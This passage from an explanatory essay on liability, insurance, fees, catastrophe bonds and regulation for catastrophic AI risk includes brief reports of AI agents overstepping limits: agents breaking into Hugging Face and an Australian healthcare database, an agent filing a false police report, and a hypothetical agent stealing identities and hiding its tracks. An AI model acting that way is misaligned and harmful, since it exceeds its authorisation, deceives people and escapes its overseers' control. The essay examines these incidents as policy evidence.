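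A further obstacle is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), which forbids states to use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case, a group that would include nearly everyone a catastrophe would kill. A jury may still consider the danger to others when it judges how badly the defendant behaved, but it may not add damages directly for that harm, as Weil's formula does. Weil could argue that the ruling doesn't apply when the catastrophe didn't happen and nobody was injured by it, though a court might find it even less acceptable to punish a company for harm that never occurred.

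Legislation could remove some of these barriers. A state can abolish the malice requirement or impose strict liability by statute, but neither a state nor Congress can override the Constitution. Weil thinks a statute would still help, because part of the Court's concern is fair notice to defendants of how severe a penalty might be. A published formula would give developers that notice. It would not address the Court's other concern in *Philip Morris*, that a defendant cannot properly defend itself against claims by people who are not in court. In *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), the Court limited punitive damages for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill to the amount of compensation. Congress could change that rule because it comes from maritime law, not the Constitution.

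Weil also wants states to change how they value a death. In almost every state, relatives can sue for what they lost and the estate for what the victim suffered before dying, but nobody can sue for the value of the victim's own life. Applied literally, these rules would set the damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero. Weil doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would apply them that way.

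### What lawmakers have taken up

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* recommends expanding punitive damages to cover catastrophic, uninsurable risks. It also recommends strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses.

Lawmakers have worked on narrower questions. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, which he describes in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025). Suppose someone tells an AI agent to start a profitable business, and it steals people's identities and covers its tracks. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort, and if neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended or could reasonably have foreseen the agent's conduct. The bill would create a form of the strict liability that Weil's plan needs, but it concerns who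 pays for harm that has already happened.

Colorado replaced its AI Act in 2026 with a law that divides fault between developers and the companies that use their systems, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* This division of fault applies to discrimination claims, where the harm is usually small enough for the defendants to pay for.

Weil expects legislatures to be hard to persuade, since tort reform statutes almost always limit liability. He thinks this could change if they seriously considered banning or pausing AI development, because making developers pay for the risks they create would then look like the moderate option.

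## Compulsory insurance, government fees and catastrophe bonds

Developers pay punitive damages only after their models have hurt someone. Lawmakers could instead make them pay before anything goes wrong, through compulsory insurance, a government fee on training, or bonds whose investors lose their money if a disaster happens. They could draw some lessons from the compulsory scheme that the United States has had for nuclear power since 1957.

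### How America insures its reactors

In the 1950s insurers would not cover nuclear plants, and the industry's backers argued that nobody would build one without a limit on liability. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act. The Act requires reactor owners to accept liability for all damages that courts award to the public and, after a severe release of radiation, to give up most of their legal defenses. In exchange, it caps what they owe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives July 2025 figures for who would pay after an accident.

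| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurer of the site | $500 million |
| Retrospective pool | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5% more, or $0.75 billion |
| Damage above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress votes the money | No set amount |

Reactor owners pay into the pool only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so victims could wait more than six years for the full $15 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't specify where Congress would find any further money.

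No American nuclear accident has yet used up the private insurance. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid evacuated families' living expenses, and claims and legal costs came to about $71 million. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. Liability for a similar American accident, with three reactors failing at one site, would be capped at $47.8 billion.

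Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry part of the cost of the worst accidents. Suppose a reactor has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of doing $90 billion of damage. The expected harm is $900,000 a year, of which the industry would pay $163,000 and victims or taxpayers would bear the other $737,000. If the chance were one in a million, they would bear about $74,000. The size of the subsidy therefore depends on a probability that nobody knows well.

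Supporters reply that victims get a more certain and perhaps faster payment than from an ordinary lawsuit. This is a fair point, because an owner with $10 billion of assets couldn't pay $90 billion even without a liability cap, and the pool adds money from owners who had nothing to do with the accident.

But that arrangement does little to punish the owner at fault. A company with one reactor would pay $166 million after causing the worst accident imaginable. That is about 1% of the pool, and the same amount that the owner of a reactor that had no accident would pay. The company at fault would also lose its plant, which is probably the greater deterrent.

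### What the nuclear insurers did for safety

American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the private cover, inspects plants, shares its reports and recommendations with their owners, and charges more for riskier plants. Premiums average only about $1.5 million a year per site, or 0.3% of the cover.

A second insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers damage to the plants themselves. It is a mutual, meaning its policyholders own it. Members must also belong to the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, so a utility that rejected the institute's peer reviews could not remain in the mutual.

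Trout (2026) writes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that serious safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen more than tenfold while output per plant has risen, and he gives insurers much of the credit. It is hard to say how much they deserve, because federal regulators license every reactor and owners had their own reasons to prevent another accident like Three Mile Island, which happened after insurers had been covering reactors for two decades.

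### A mutual for AI developers

In 2024 Trout proposed a similar system for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Developers would be strictly liable for them, up to a cap. He suggested that a cap far above $200 billion would reduce how much AI developers build without making them more careful. Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could sue the developer but not the companies using its model. Insurers would then have to set aside money for an accident under one policy instead of thousands.

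His 2025 article is more specific about the insurance. Trout recommends a mandate with these features:

- It applies only to the few developers training the most advanced models.
- It covers only specific catastrophic harms, and insurers can't exclude the usual suspects, such as failures of critical infrastructure or chemical, biological and nuclear harm.
- Each developer needs cover of about $2 billion or more.
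- The insurer must have a high financial rating and can't be a pure captive, meaning a subsidiary that insures only its parent.

The ban on captives matters because Alphabet and Microsoft already own them. A captive pays claims with its parent's money and answers to its parent's managers, so it is unlikely to stop them from taking a risk they want to take. Without the ban, smaller developers would still have to find an outside insurer, which would put them at a disadvantage.

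Since ordinary insurers are unlikely to sell $2 billion of this cover, Trout wants developers to form a mutual insurer. If they refused, the government could threaten to create a joint underwriting association, which would more or less force insurers to share the risk. The mutual should be cheaper because it would return any surplus to its members. It could also borrow the developers' engineers, who know far more about AI than insurers do.

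Trout opposes a broad mandate that would require, say, $100 million of cover from everyone who builds or uses AI. Insurers would compete for this business by underpricing it and waiting to see what claims came in. They would exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it. If it didn't, catastrophes would still be a minor part of a policy covering mostly everyday mistakes, so few insurers would hire specialists to study them. The largest developers would meet the requirement through captives, which are insurers they own themselves. Customers already push developers to fix everyday mistakes, so most of the money spent running the mandate would go toward the risks where it added least.

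Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has an interest in a larger market for AI insurance. He says he did the research before joining and that the company didn't fund it. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry dismissed the company's 2026 warnings as overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. But most of the business under the narrow mandate would go to a mutual owned by the developers, so the mandate isn't an obvious sales pitch.

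A bigger problem is that $2 billion is a small sum for these companies. Anthropic raised 40 times as much in its share offering. Even if the premium were 10% of the limit, it would be $200 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue for the first half of 2026. Neither the cover nor the premium would change its incentives much. The policy would change its behavior mainly if the insurer could inspect its models and refuse to cover it, because a developer without cover would be breaking the law.

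It is unclear whether a mutual would use that power well. If five developers shared a $2 billion claim equally, the one at fault would pay $400 million, so without close inspection it would have less reason to be careful than if it were uninsured. Its rivals would each lose $400 million too, so they would have reason to insist on strict inspections. But they would face the same inspections themselves, which might make them prefer lenient ones. They might also be tempted to shut out a competitor, although Trout notes that the antitrust exemption for insurers doesn't allow boycotts.

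An insurer's incentives would also depend on the liability rule. Under negligence, courts usually judge a company's precautions against normal practice in its industry, so an insurer that covered the whole industry could reduce its claims by keeping that standard low. Strict liability removes that incentive because the insurer pays however low the standard is.

The history of American workplace safety offers some support for combining clear liability with insurance. In the 1910s, states made employers responsible for their workers' injuries, and insurers sent safety engineers into factories. Trout reports that injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, thanks to better technology and safety practices. But engineers could learn which practices prevented factory injuries because those injuries were common, and AI catastrophes are too rare to learn from in this way.

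A $2 billion policy could compensate the victims if an escaped model caused a few hundred million dollars of damage, but it would cover 0.02% of the harm from an accident that killed a million people. It also gives a developer little extra reason to take precautions that help only against disasters that large.

### Help from taxpayers or rivals

CSIS proposes federal coverage on top of the private layers. Insurers or developers would bear roughly the first $500 million in losses, an industry pool would pay the next tens of billions, and the government would cover losses beyond that. The figures come from a sketch by Trout and colleagues. CSIS wants Congress to prepare the program now but wait for data from a national incident database before deciding how much it should cover.

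Federal cover could reduce the damage that follows a disaster. After September 11, construction projects stalled because banks wouldn't lend to builders who couldn't get terrorism insurance. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage might cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a slump and insurers withdrew their cover.

The program would do less to prevent the disaster. CSIS bases it on the Price-Anderson Act, but that Act leaves Congress free to pay nothing above the cap. A guaranteed payment would protect victims better but give developers more reason to expect a rescue. The backstop would also have a cost even if it never paid out, just as fire insurance does for a house that never burns down, although CSIS argues otherwise. A 0.1% yearly chance of paying out $100 billion has an expected cost of $100 million a year, and if developers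 don't pay that amount, taxpayers are subsidizing them.

Someone would also have to decide which events count. CSIS points to the drug company Merck, which fought its insurers over about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The insurers said the attack was an act of war. The two sides settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case. CSIS therefore wants Congress to specify, before any disaster, the kind of model failure that counts, the minimum loss and the official who certifies the event.

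Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a catastrophe costs more than the responsible developer can pay, the other frontier developers should owe the rest, rather than taxpayers. He models this on American guaranty associations, through which insurers cover the claims of a competitor that fails. In his summary for the Oxford Law Blogs (2025), he says this would address developers' limited assets, their race with each other, and regulators' difficulty in keeping up with the technology.

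Suppose five developers can each pay up to $200 billion, and one of them has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $600 billion disaster. After such a disaster, that developer would lose its full $200 billion and the other four would owe $100 billion each. Halving the risk would save the first developer $1 billion a year in expected losses and each of the others $0.5 billion. The total, $3 billion a year, equals the whole benefit to society. If the safety measure that halved the risk cost $2.5 billion a year, the first developer wouldn't buy it alone, but all five could gain by sharing the cost.

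The first developer's own stake is still $200 billion, so any extra caution has to come from its rivals. They would need to know what it was doing in its laboratories and be able to insist on changes. But AI developers guard their methods closely, and antitrust law restricts what competitors can agree among themselves. Friedman's rule gives the rivals a good reason to get around these obstacles, but only for risks they believe in.

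In this example, shared liability could cover a disaster of up to $1 trillion, but not the $10 trillion accident, and it would add nothing in the case of extinction. The true limit might be lower than $1 trillion, because an AI disaster could reduce every developer's value just when payment was due.

### A fee before training

A fee doesn't have this limit, because the government collects it before any disaster happens. Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that developers pay a fee each time they train a model above a certain size. In return, the government would take on their liability for disasters that no insurer could cover. Trout measures size by effective compute, which is the amount of calculation used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms.

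The fee would equal the expected harm, calculated by multiplying the chance of each kind of disaster by its cost and adding the results. A one-in-10,000 chance of the $10 trillion accident would add $1 billion to the fee. A developer that halved that chance would save $500 million, no matter how little money it had available for damages.

Existing fees are much cruder. Nuclear plants paid a fixed indemnity fee per unit of maximum power output, so an owner could reduce it only by building a smaller plant. The federal fund for oil spills gets most of its income from a flat tax on each barrel, which careful and careless companies pay at the same rate.

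To set a fee that reflects the danger, the government needs to know the chance of disaster, but the developers who would have to pay the fee know the most about that chance. Trout proposes surveying the developers and a larger number of independent experts every year, using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the MIT psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004.

Each expert gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it. The method pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The score for an answer is

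ln(share who gave it / average share predicted),

where the average is a geometric one. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose 100 experts must say whether a new model has more than a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so experts who privately think the answer is yes predict that 35% will say yes, while those who think it is no predict 20%. If 40 experts say yes, each of them scores ln(0.40/0.25), or about +0.47, because the average prediction was about 25%. The 60 who say no each score about −0.20, because the average prediction was that about 74% would say no. At $10,000 a point, each expert who said yes earns $4,700, and the others lose $2,000 each.

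Nobody knows the result beforehand, so each expert has to choose using her own expectations.

| What she privately thinks | Score she expects for saying yes | Score she expects for saying no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.36 | −0.13 |
| No | −0.11 | +0.04 |

Both kinds of expert expect to do better by answering honestly. The government can pay everyone the same week it surveys them, without waiting for a disaster to show who was right. This makes the method suitable for questions about extinction, since a bet on extinction can never pay the winner.

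An expert gains from honesty only if they believe that most of the others are being honest too, which is one reason Trout wants independent experts to outnumber developers. Developers also have much more at stake than a few thousand dollars. A developer that lowered a $1 billion fee by 1% with a dishonest answer would save $10 million. Trout would either make the rewards much larger or ignore each developer's answers when setting its own fee. But the second remedy could tempt developers to exaggerate the risk to raise their rivals' fees.

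The method also can't correct a mistake that most experts share. It rewards them for reporting what they believe, and on AI catastrophes their beliefs differ by factors of a thousand. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

Another weakness is that Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute. If developers paid the same amount for any two models of the same size, the fee would repeat the mistake he criticizes in the nuclear fee. It would discourage large models, which may be worth doing, but it wouldn't reward a developer for making a model safer. He does mention setting an individual fee for each developer, but how much that would reward care depends on how well the experts can tell one developer's safeguards from another's.

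### Where the money goes

Trout would spend the proceeds partly on safety research, which developers neglect because their rivals share the benefits. Under a method called quadratic financing, each developer would choose which projects to support, and the government would top up the contributions so that a project received

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²,

where each *c* is one developer's contribution. If one developer gives $5 million, the project gets $5 million and no public money. If five developers give $1 million each, the project gets $25 million, of which the government pays $20 million. The formula favors research that several developers find useful, which is the research that each would otherwise leave to the others. It also gives a developer a reason to split its contribution between false names, so the government would have to watch for fraud and secret deals.

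Returning money to the industry this way preserves a developer's incentive to be careful, provided that its refund doesn't rise with the fee it pays. The incentive comes from the extra amount the developer pays for extra risk.

For the same reason, the fee would work even if the government could never provide the cover it promised. After an extinction, there would be no liability for it to take over. But the developer's incentive comes from the fee, which it pays in advance and which is lower for a safer model, so the promise of cover adds nothing to that incentive. Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who argued a century ago for taxing activities by the harm they do to others. For smaller disasters, the promise could even make developers less careful once they had paid.

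The government fee is the only one of these designs that can put a price on extinction. With eight billion lives valued at $10 million each, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would add $80 billion to the fee, about as much as Anthropic raised in its share offering. A one-in-10,000 chance would add $8 trillion, four times the company's market value, or $800 billion if each life were valued at $1 million. Nobody would train a model at those prices, so the fee would amount to a ban.

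The government could set a lower fee that developers could afford, but this would charge them for only a small part of the risk. The extinction charge would be $80 billion if experts put the probability at one in a million, and $80 million if they put it at one in a billion. The tax is sound in theory, but in practice, whether the government bans a model or barely charges for it could depend on which experts it asks.

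### How an AI catastrophe bond would work

Private investors might be better at putting a price on disasters they could lose money on. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose that developers issue catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Daniel Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, and his co-author is the same Gabriel Weil who proposed punitive damages for near misses. Their bond would work in four steps:

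1. The developer sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that exists to hold the bond's money.
2. Investors buy the bond, and the vehicle keeps their money as collateral in safe assets.
3. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, much like an insurance premium.
4. If a disaster meets the bond's trigger, the vehicle releases some or all of the collateral to pay for the damage. If not, investors get their money back when the bond ends.

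The full amount is in the vehicle from the start, so victims don't have to worry that an insurer has promised more than it can pay. This also makes the cover expensive, because the same dollar can't back several policies at once.

Reti and Weil guess that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year. Investors in catastrophe bonds also want a reward for taking the risk, usually two to five times the expected loss, and more when they don't understand the risk well. Adding a reward of four to six times the expected loss gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. On a $400 million bond paying 12%, the developer would owe $48 million a year.

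The coupon would partly reflect how dangerous investors thought the developer was, but nobody could work out the exact risk without knowing how large a reward investors wanted for bearing it. A 12% coupon could mean an expected loss of 2% and a reward of 10%, or an expected loss of 4% and a reward of 8%. Comparing developers would be more useful. If two issued bonds with the same trigger and one had to pay 14% while the other paid 10%, investors presumably thought the first was riskier.

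Reti and Weil would also tie the coupon to an index of each developer's safety practices, based on independent tests and audits. The safer developer in this example would save $16 million a year on a $400 million bond. That might pay for some extra testing, but it wouldn't persuade a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue to delay a model. The audits might have more effect than the discount, because developers would have to publish information they now keep private.

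### Why buyers would ignore extinction

A catastrophe bond's price can't reflect the risk of extinction, for much the same reason that a share's price can't. If everyone dies, an investor loses her money whether it is in the bond or in a government bill.

Suppose the bill pays 4% and, if humanity survives, there is a 2% chance that the bond's trigger wipes out her money. If she wants no extra reward for taking risk, she needs a coupon of about 2.1% on top of the bill's interest, whether she thinks the chance of extinction is zero or 50%.

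Reti and Weil argue that better safety practices would make both extinction and the disasters the bond covers less likely. That is plausible for precautions such as better monitoring. But a developer that reduced only the risk of extinction would get no discount from investors, and the safety index would help only if its designers gave weight to a danger that investors didn't care about.

### When should the bond pay?

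Reti and Weil consider three kinds of trigger. A court judgment against the developer would be accurate, but victims and investors might wait years for it. A parametric trigger would pay when a measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources. It would be quick, but somebody would have to define the event. An index trigger would pay when AI losses across the whole industry passed a certain total. Nobody would need to prove which developer was responsible, but careless developers would share the cost of their accidents with careful ones. A possible compromise is to set the money aside when a measurable event occurs and pay it out after a court has ruled.

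The July attack on Hugging Face shows why the definition of a catastrophe bond's trigger matters. If the trigger were an AI agent breaking into outside computers, investors could have lost all their money over an incident that did limited damage, whereas a trigger of $1 billion in court damages would not have been met.

Readers of the proposal raised harder cases. An AI system might control money held in a person's name, trick someone into helping it, or work with systems from several developers. It might also help someone obtain a biological weapon, which that person then releases. In each case, hundreds of millions of dollars of investors' money would depend on whether AI had caused the disaster, and the investors could afford good lawyers. Hurricane bonds avoid much of this problem because weather stations can measure wind speed.

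### Would anyone buy them?

Investors like hurricane bonds partly because storms have little to do with the stock market. An AI disaster would probably lower AI companies' share prices, so investors could lose money on an AI catastrophe bond and on their other holdings at the same time. They would want a higher coupon in return. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks while holding the bonds. But this bet loses money whenever those stocks rise, and someone else has to take the other side of it.

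The proposed market would be small. If five developers each spent $10 million a year on coupons, they could support between $350 million and $500 million of bonds. Reti and Weil think wider participation or a legal requirement could raise this to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would cover just 0.05% of the $10 trillion accident. At a 12% coupon, bonds covering a $1 trillion disaster would cost $120 billion a year, nearly four times Anthropic's annualized revenue for the first half of 2026. Catastrophe bonds could therefore add to insurance for disasters costing a few billion dollars, but they couldn't provide the missing cover for much larger ones.

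Developers have little reason to issue the bonds voluntarily, because they would pay five to seven times the expected loss for cover, and part of the benefit would go to victims they could not have paid anyway. Reti and Weil suggest that regulators could require developers to issue a minimum amount of bonds as a condition of a licence.

They add that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they disliked the trigger or already owned too many technology shares. Under a licensing rule, any of these reasons would keep a model off the market.

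## Whether the argument shows that regulation is necessary

Even if the market gives AI developers too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, and almost none to prevent extinction, it doesn't follow that governments should regulate them. The economist Harold Demsetz complained in 1969 that reformers tend to compare a flawed market with an ideal government, when the real choice is between two flawed institutions. The argument for regulation therefore needs the further premise that regulators would prevent more of these disasters, at an acceptable cost, than courts and insurers could.

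Steven Shavell offered a way to make that comparison in his 1984 article *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. He asked whether companies or regulators know more about a risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He thought knowledge and cost usually favor liability, while inability to pay and the chance of escaping suit favor regulation.

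### What developers know and what they can pay

Developers know more than any government about how they trained their models and what extra safeguards would cost, so a regulator will sometimes demand precautions that aren't worth the money and overlook some that are. Weil adds that a regulator, unlike a jury, has to decide how strict to be before anything has gone wrong.

Developers' knowledge advantage over regulators is smaller for the worst risks, because developers can't fully explain how their models work. Governments also hold secret information about biological weapons and foreign hackers, and a regulator could collect reports of near misses from every company. A developer's knowledge protects the public only if the developer has a reason to act on it, and the strength of that reason depends partly on how much the developer could pay in damages.

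Suppose two developers could each adopt a safety measure that would halve their yearly risk of catastrophe, which is 1% for one and 0.01% for the other. Each developer knows its own risk, but the regulator can't tell which is which, so it must require the measure from both or from neither. The table shows society's yearly gain after subtracting the cost of the measure.

| Possible harm | Each firm's stake | Cost of the measure per firm | Gain if the regulator requires it of both | Gain under strict liability | Best possible gain |
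|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | $2 billion | $1.05 billion | None, because neither adopts it | $3 billion |
| $1 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $2 billion | $1.05 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| $20 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $30 billion | $41 billion | None, because neither adopts it | $70 billion |

In the middle row, liability gives the best possible result, because the riskier developer adopts the measure and the safer one doesn't. The regulator wastes almost $2 billion by imposing it on both. In the other rows, the harm is so far beyond what the developers could pay that even the riskier one doesn't adopt the measure, and the regulator's crude rule is much better than nothing. The rule's advantage grows with the size of the harm, if the regulator has chosen a measure that works.

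### Who might escape a lawsuit

A developer pays no damages if nobody can trace the harm to it, or if the law gives the victims no claim. In an example from Weil, Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it and start to catch up, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and OpenAI's rushed model hurts someone. Meta added to the danger, but the chain of events is too long for the victim to plausibly sue Meta. Weil adds that liability is hard to enforce against foreign developers with few assets in the victims' country, and against governments, which are often immune from suit and may one day run the most powerful models themselves.

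Courts are still deciding how far developers are liable even when victims know which product was involved. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss claims by survivors and families over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that established law doesn't recognize such claims. By contrast, *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Dinçer, 2025) describes a ruling by a federal judge, also in Florida, that the chatbot service Character.AI was a product under product liability law, which let a mother pursue her claim over her son's suicide. California has forbidden developers to argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

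The result of this test is mixed. Ordinary victims may find it easier to sue than a few years ago, but liability law still largely fails to cover harms that involve long causal chains, foreign developers or state-run models. Regulators would also struggle with foreign developers and state-run models.

### The cost of running each system

Liability usually has a cost advantage over regulation, because courts cost little until someone is hurt, while a regulator has to inspect every company every year, including the careful ones. But only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a regulator would have few to inspect. An agency with 500 staff at $300,000 each would cost $150 million a year. If the accident that kills a million people and does $10 trillion of harm has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening each year, the agency would pay for itself by reducing that chance by 15%.

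Inspecting the many thousands of businesses that use the models would cost far more than inspecting the developers, and most of these businesses' mistakes are small enough for courts and insurers to handle. The test therefore supports regulating the developers and leaving most of their customers to tort law. Salaries would probably be a small cost compared with delaying useful products.

Shavell concluded that it is often best to combine regulation and liability, because a regulator can impose a minimum standard that a judgment-proof firm would otherwise ignore, while liability gives the firm a reason to deal with dangers the rules have missed. Applied to frontier AI, his tests support some regulation of the largest risks, but not replacing tort law.

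### Rules before harm and penalties after it

A regulator can act before a disaster by licensing developers, requiring tests and audits, or ordering a company to stop. Because these measures change decisions before any harm occurs, they can work even against the risk of extinction.

Voting also differs from trading shares. An investor who sells her shares because she fears extinction leaves the danger unchanged, but a voter can support a rule that binds every developer. She can therefore demand protection for her life without having to find someone who will pay her for being right. Voters couldn't punish a government after an extinction, but they can judge it beforehand on how it treats the risk. They may not do so, since most elections are decided on other issues.

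Rules need penalties to enforce them, and if the penalty is a fine, a company again stands to lose much less than a catastrophe would cost. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model at most 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At the revenue rate Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026, its maximum fine would be just under $1 billion. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing would face at most €15 million.

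A capped fine can still deter more than a much larger damages award, because the regulator can impose it without waiting for a catastrophe. Suppose a required precaution would halve a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of the $10 trillion accident. The precaution would be worth $500 million a year to society, but shareholders with $2 trillion at stake would save only $100 million a year in expected losses. If the regulator had an even chance of catching a developer that skipped the precaution, a $1 billion fine would add $500 million to the expected cost of skipping it.

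The fine is too small to change the shareholders' decision when the risk is high. If the yearly chance of the accident were 1%, halving it would be worth $50 billion a year. The shareholders would save $10 billion in expected losses, and the same fine would add $500 million to their incentive, so they would still reject a $20 billion precaution. An order to withdraw the model could cost them far more than the fine, and they couldn't pay to keep the model in use.

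### What current laws require

The EU's AI Act requires the providers of the most capable models to test them, assess and reduce the largest risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Act does much more than put a price on harm, and it applies to American companies that sell in Europe.

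However, the Act mostly concerns models that companies put on the European market, and it generally exempts research and testing before release. This gap matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outside organizations, but legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

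American states have focused on requiring developers to disclose what they do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, which include incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must also report serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about as much as Anthropic received in revenue every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026.

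New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports. Its penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original version would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban. Neither state requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Disclosure could still help the other mechanisms work, since insurers can use a published safety plan to decide what to check, and courts can use it as evidence of what a developer knew.

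States including Illinois, with SB 315, have addressed frontier AI, but Congress might override some of their rules. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed in November that stricter state laws should remain in force. The Trump administration has spent a year trying to override state AI laws through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

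The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. According to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), it calls on companies to set up internal controls and use outside evaluators and auditors, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards. Outside auditors might well find problems that a developer has missed. But a developer can abandon the accord without breaking any law, so the accord mainly helps companies that already want to be careful.

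### A lawsuit to stop development

On November 12, 2026, four American nonprofits sought a court prohibition instead. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop these companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one each had on that date, and to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable AI (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*).

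The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets judges stop business practices that break other laws. According to Bot Mutiny, they call five practices unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves, each generation building the next
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
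- releasing models that their developers may be unable to contain

They also call this conduct a public nuisance, the traditional legal term for endangering the health or comfort of a whole community.

The Unfair Competition Law suits a case like this because private plaintiffs can use it to win an injunction but not damages, so the nonprofits don't need to wait for a disaster or find a defendant rich enough to pay for one. Their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, says that California law allows a freeze before a mass-casualty event occurs.

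Much of the evidence consists of the developers' own warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes very badly, and the passage in Anthropic's prospectus about insurers' limited capacity. It also lists break-ins by AI agents, including one into an Australian government healthcare database, and a false report an agent sent to the Philadelphia police. These incidents are better evidence of lost control than an executive's guess about the future, though none came close to a catastrophe.

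The first obstacle is that private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the nonprofits may meet this requirement.

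The injunction will be harder to win. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of safety problems persuasive, but points out that proof of a serious risk doesn't establish that a judge may halt a whole category of technology. He also thinks the nonprofits wrongly infer from developers' incomplete understanding of their models that developers have no useful control over them. Doctors, for example, can safely use some medicines that nobody fully understands.

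Judges also need to know exactly what they are forbidding. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to stop Anthropic from training on music publishers' lyrics while their copyright case continued, partly because the details of the order they wanted were "elusive and poorly defined", as TechTarget's *Anthropic's early lawsuit win pushes courts forward on fair use* reports. A ban on "more capable" systems could have the same problem, because a new model might be better at chemistry and worse at programming, or no better at anything but much cheaper to run.

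No defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled when Bot Mutiny reviewed the case on November 13. State governments are seeking similar orders. Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request was still pending in November, according to the Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure those models are aligned with human values.

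If the nonprofits win, it will show that courts can already prohibit dangerous AI development, which weakens the case for a new statute. If they lose because judges lack that power, anyone who wants a prohibition will have to ask a legislature. But even a complete victory would bind only the five developers, so their competitors could catch up.

### Tort law at the center or in support

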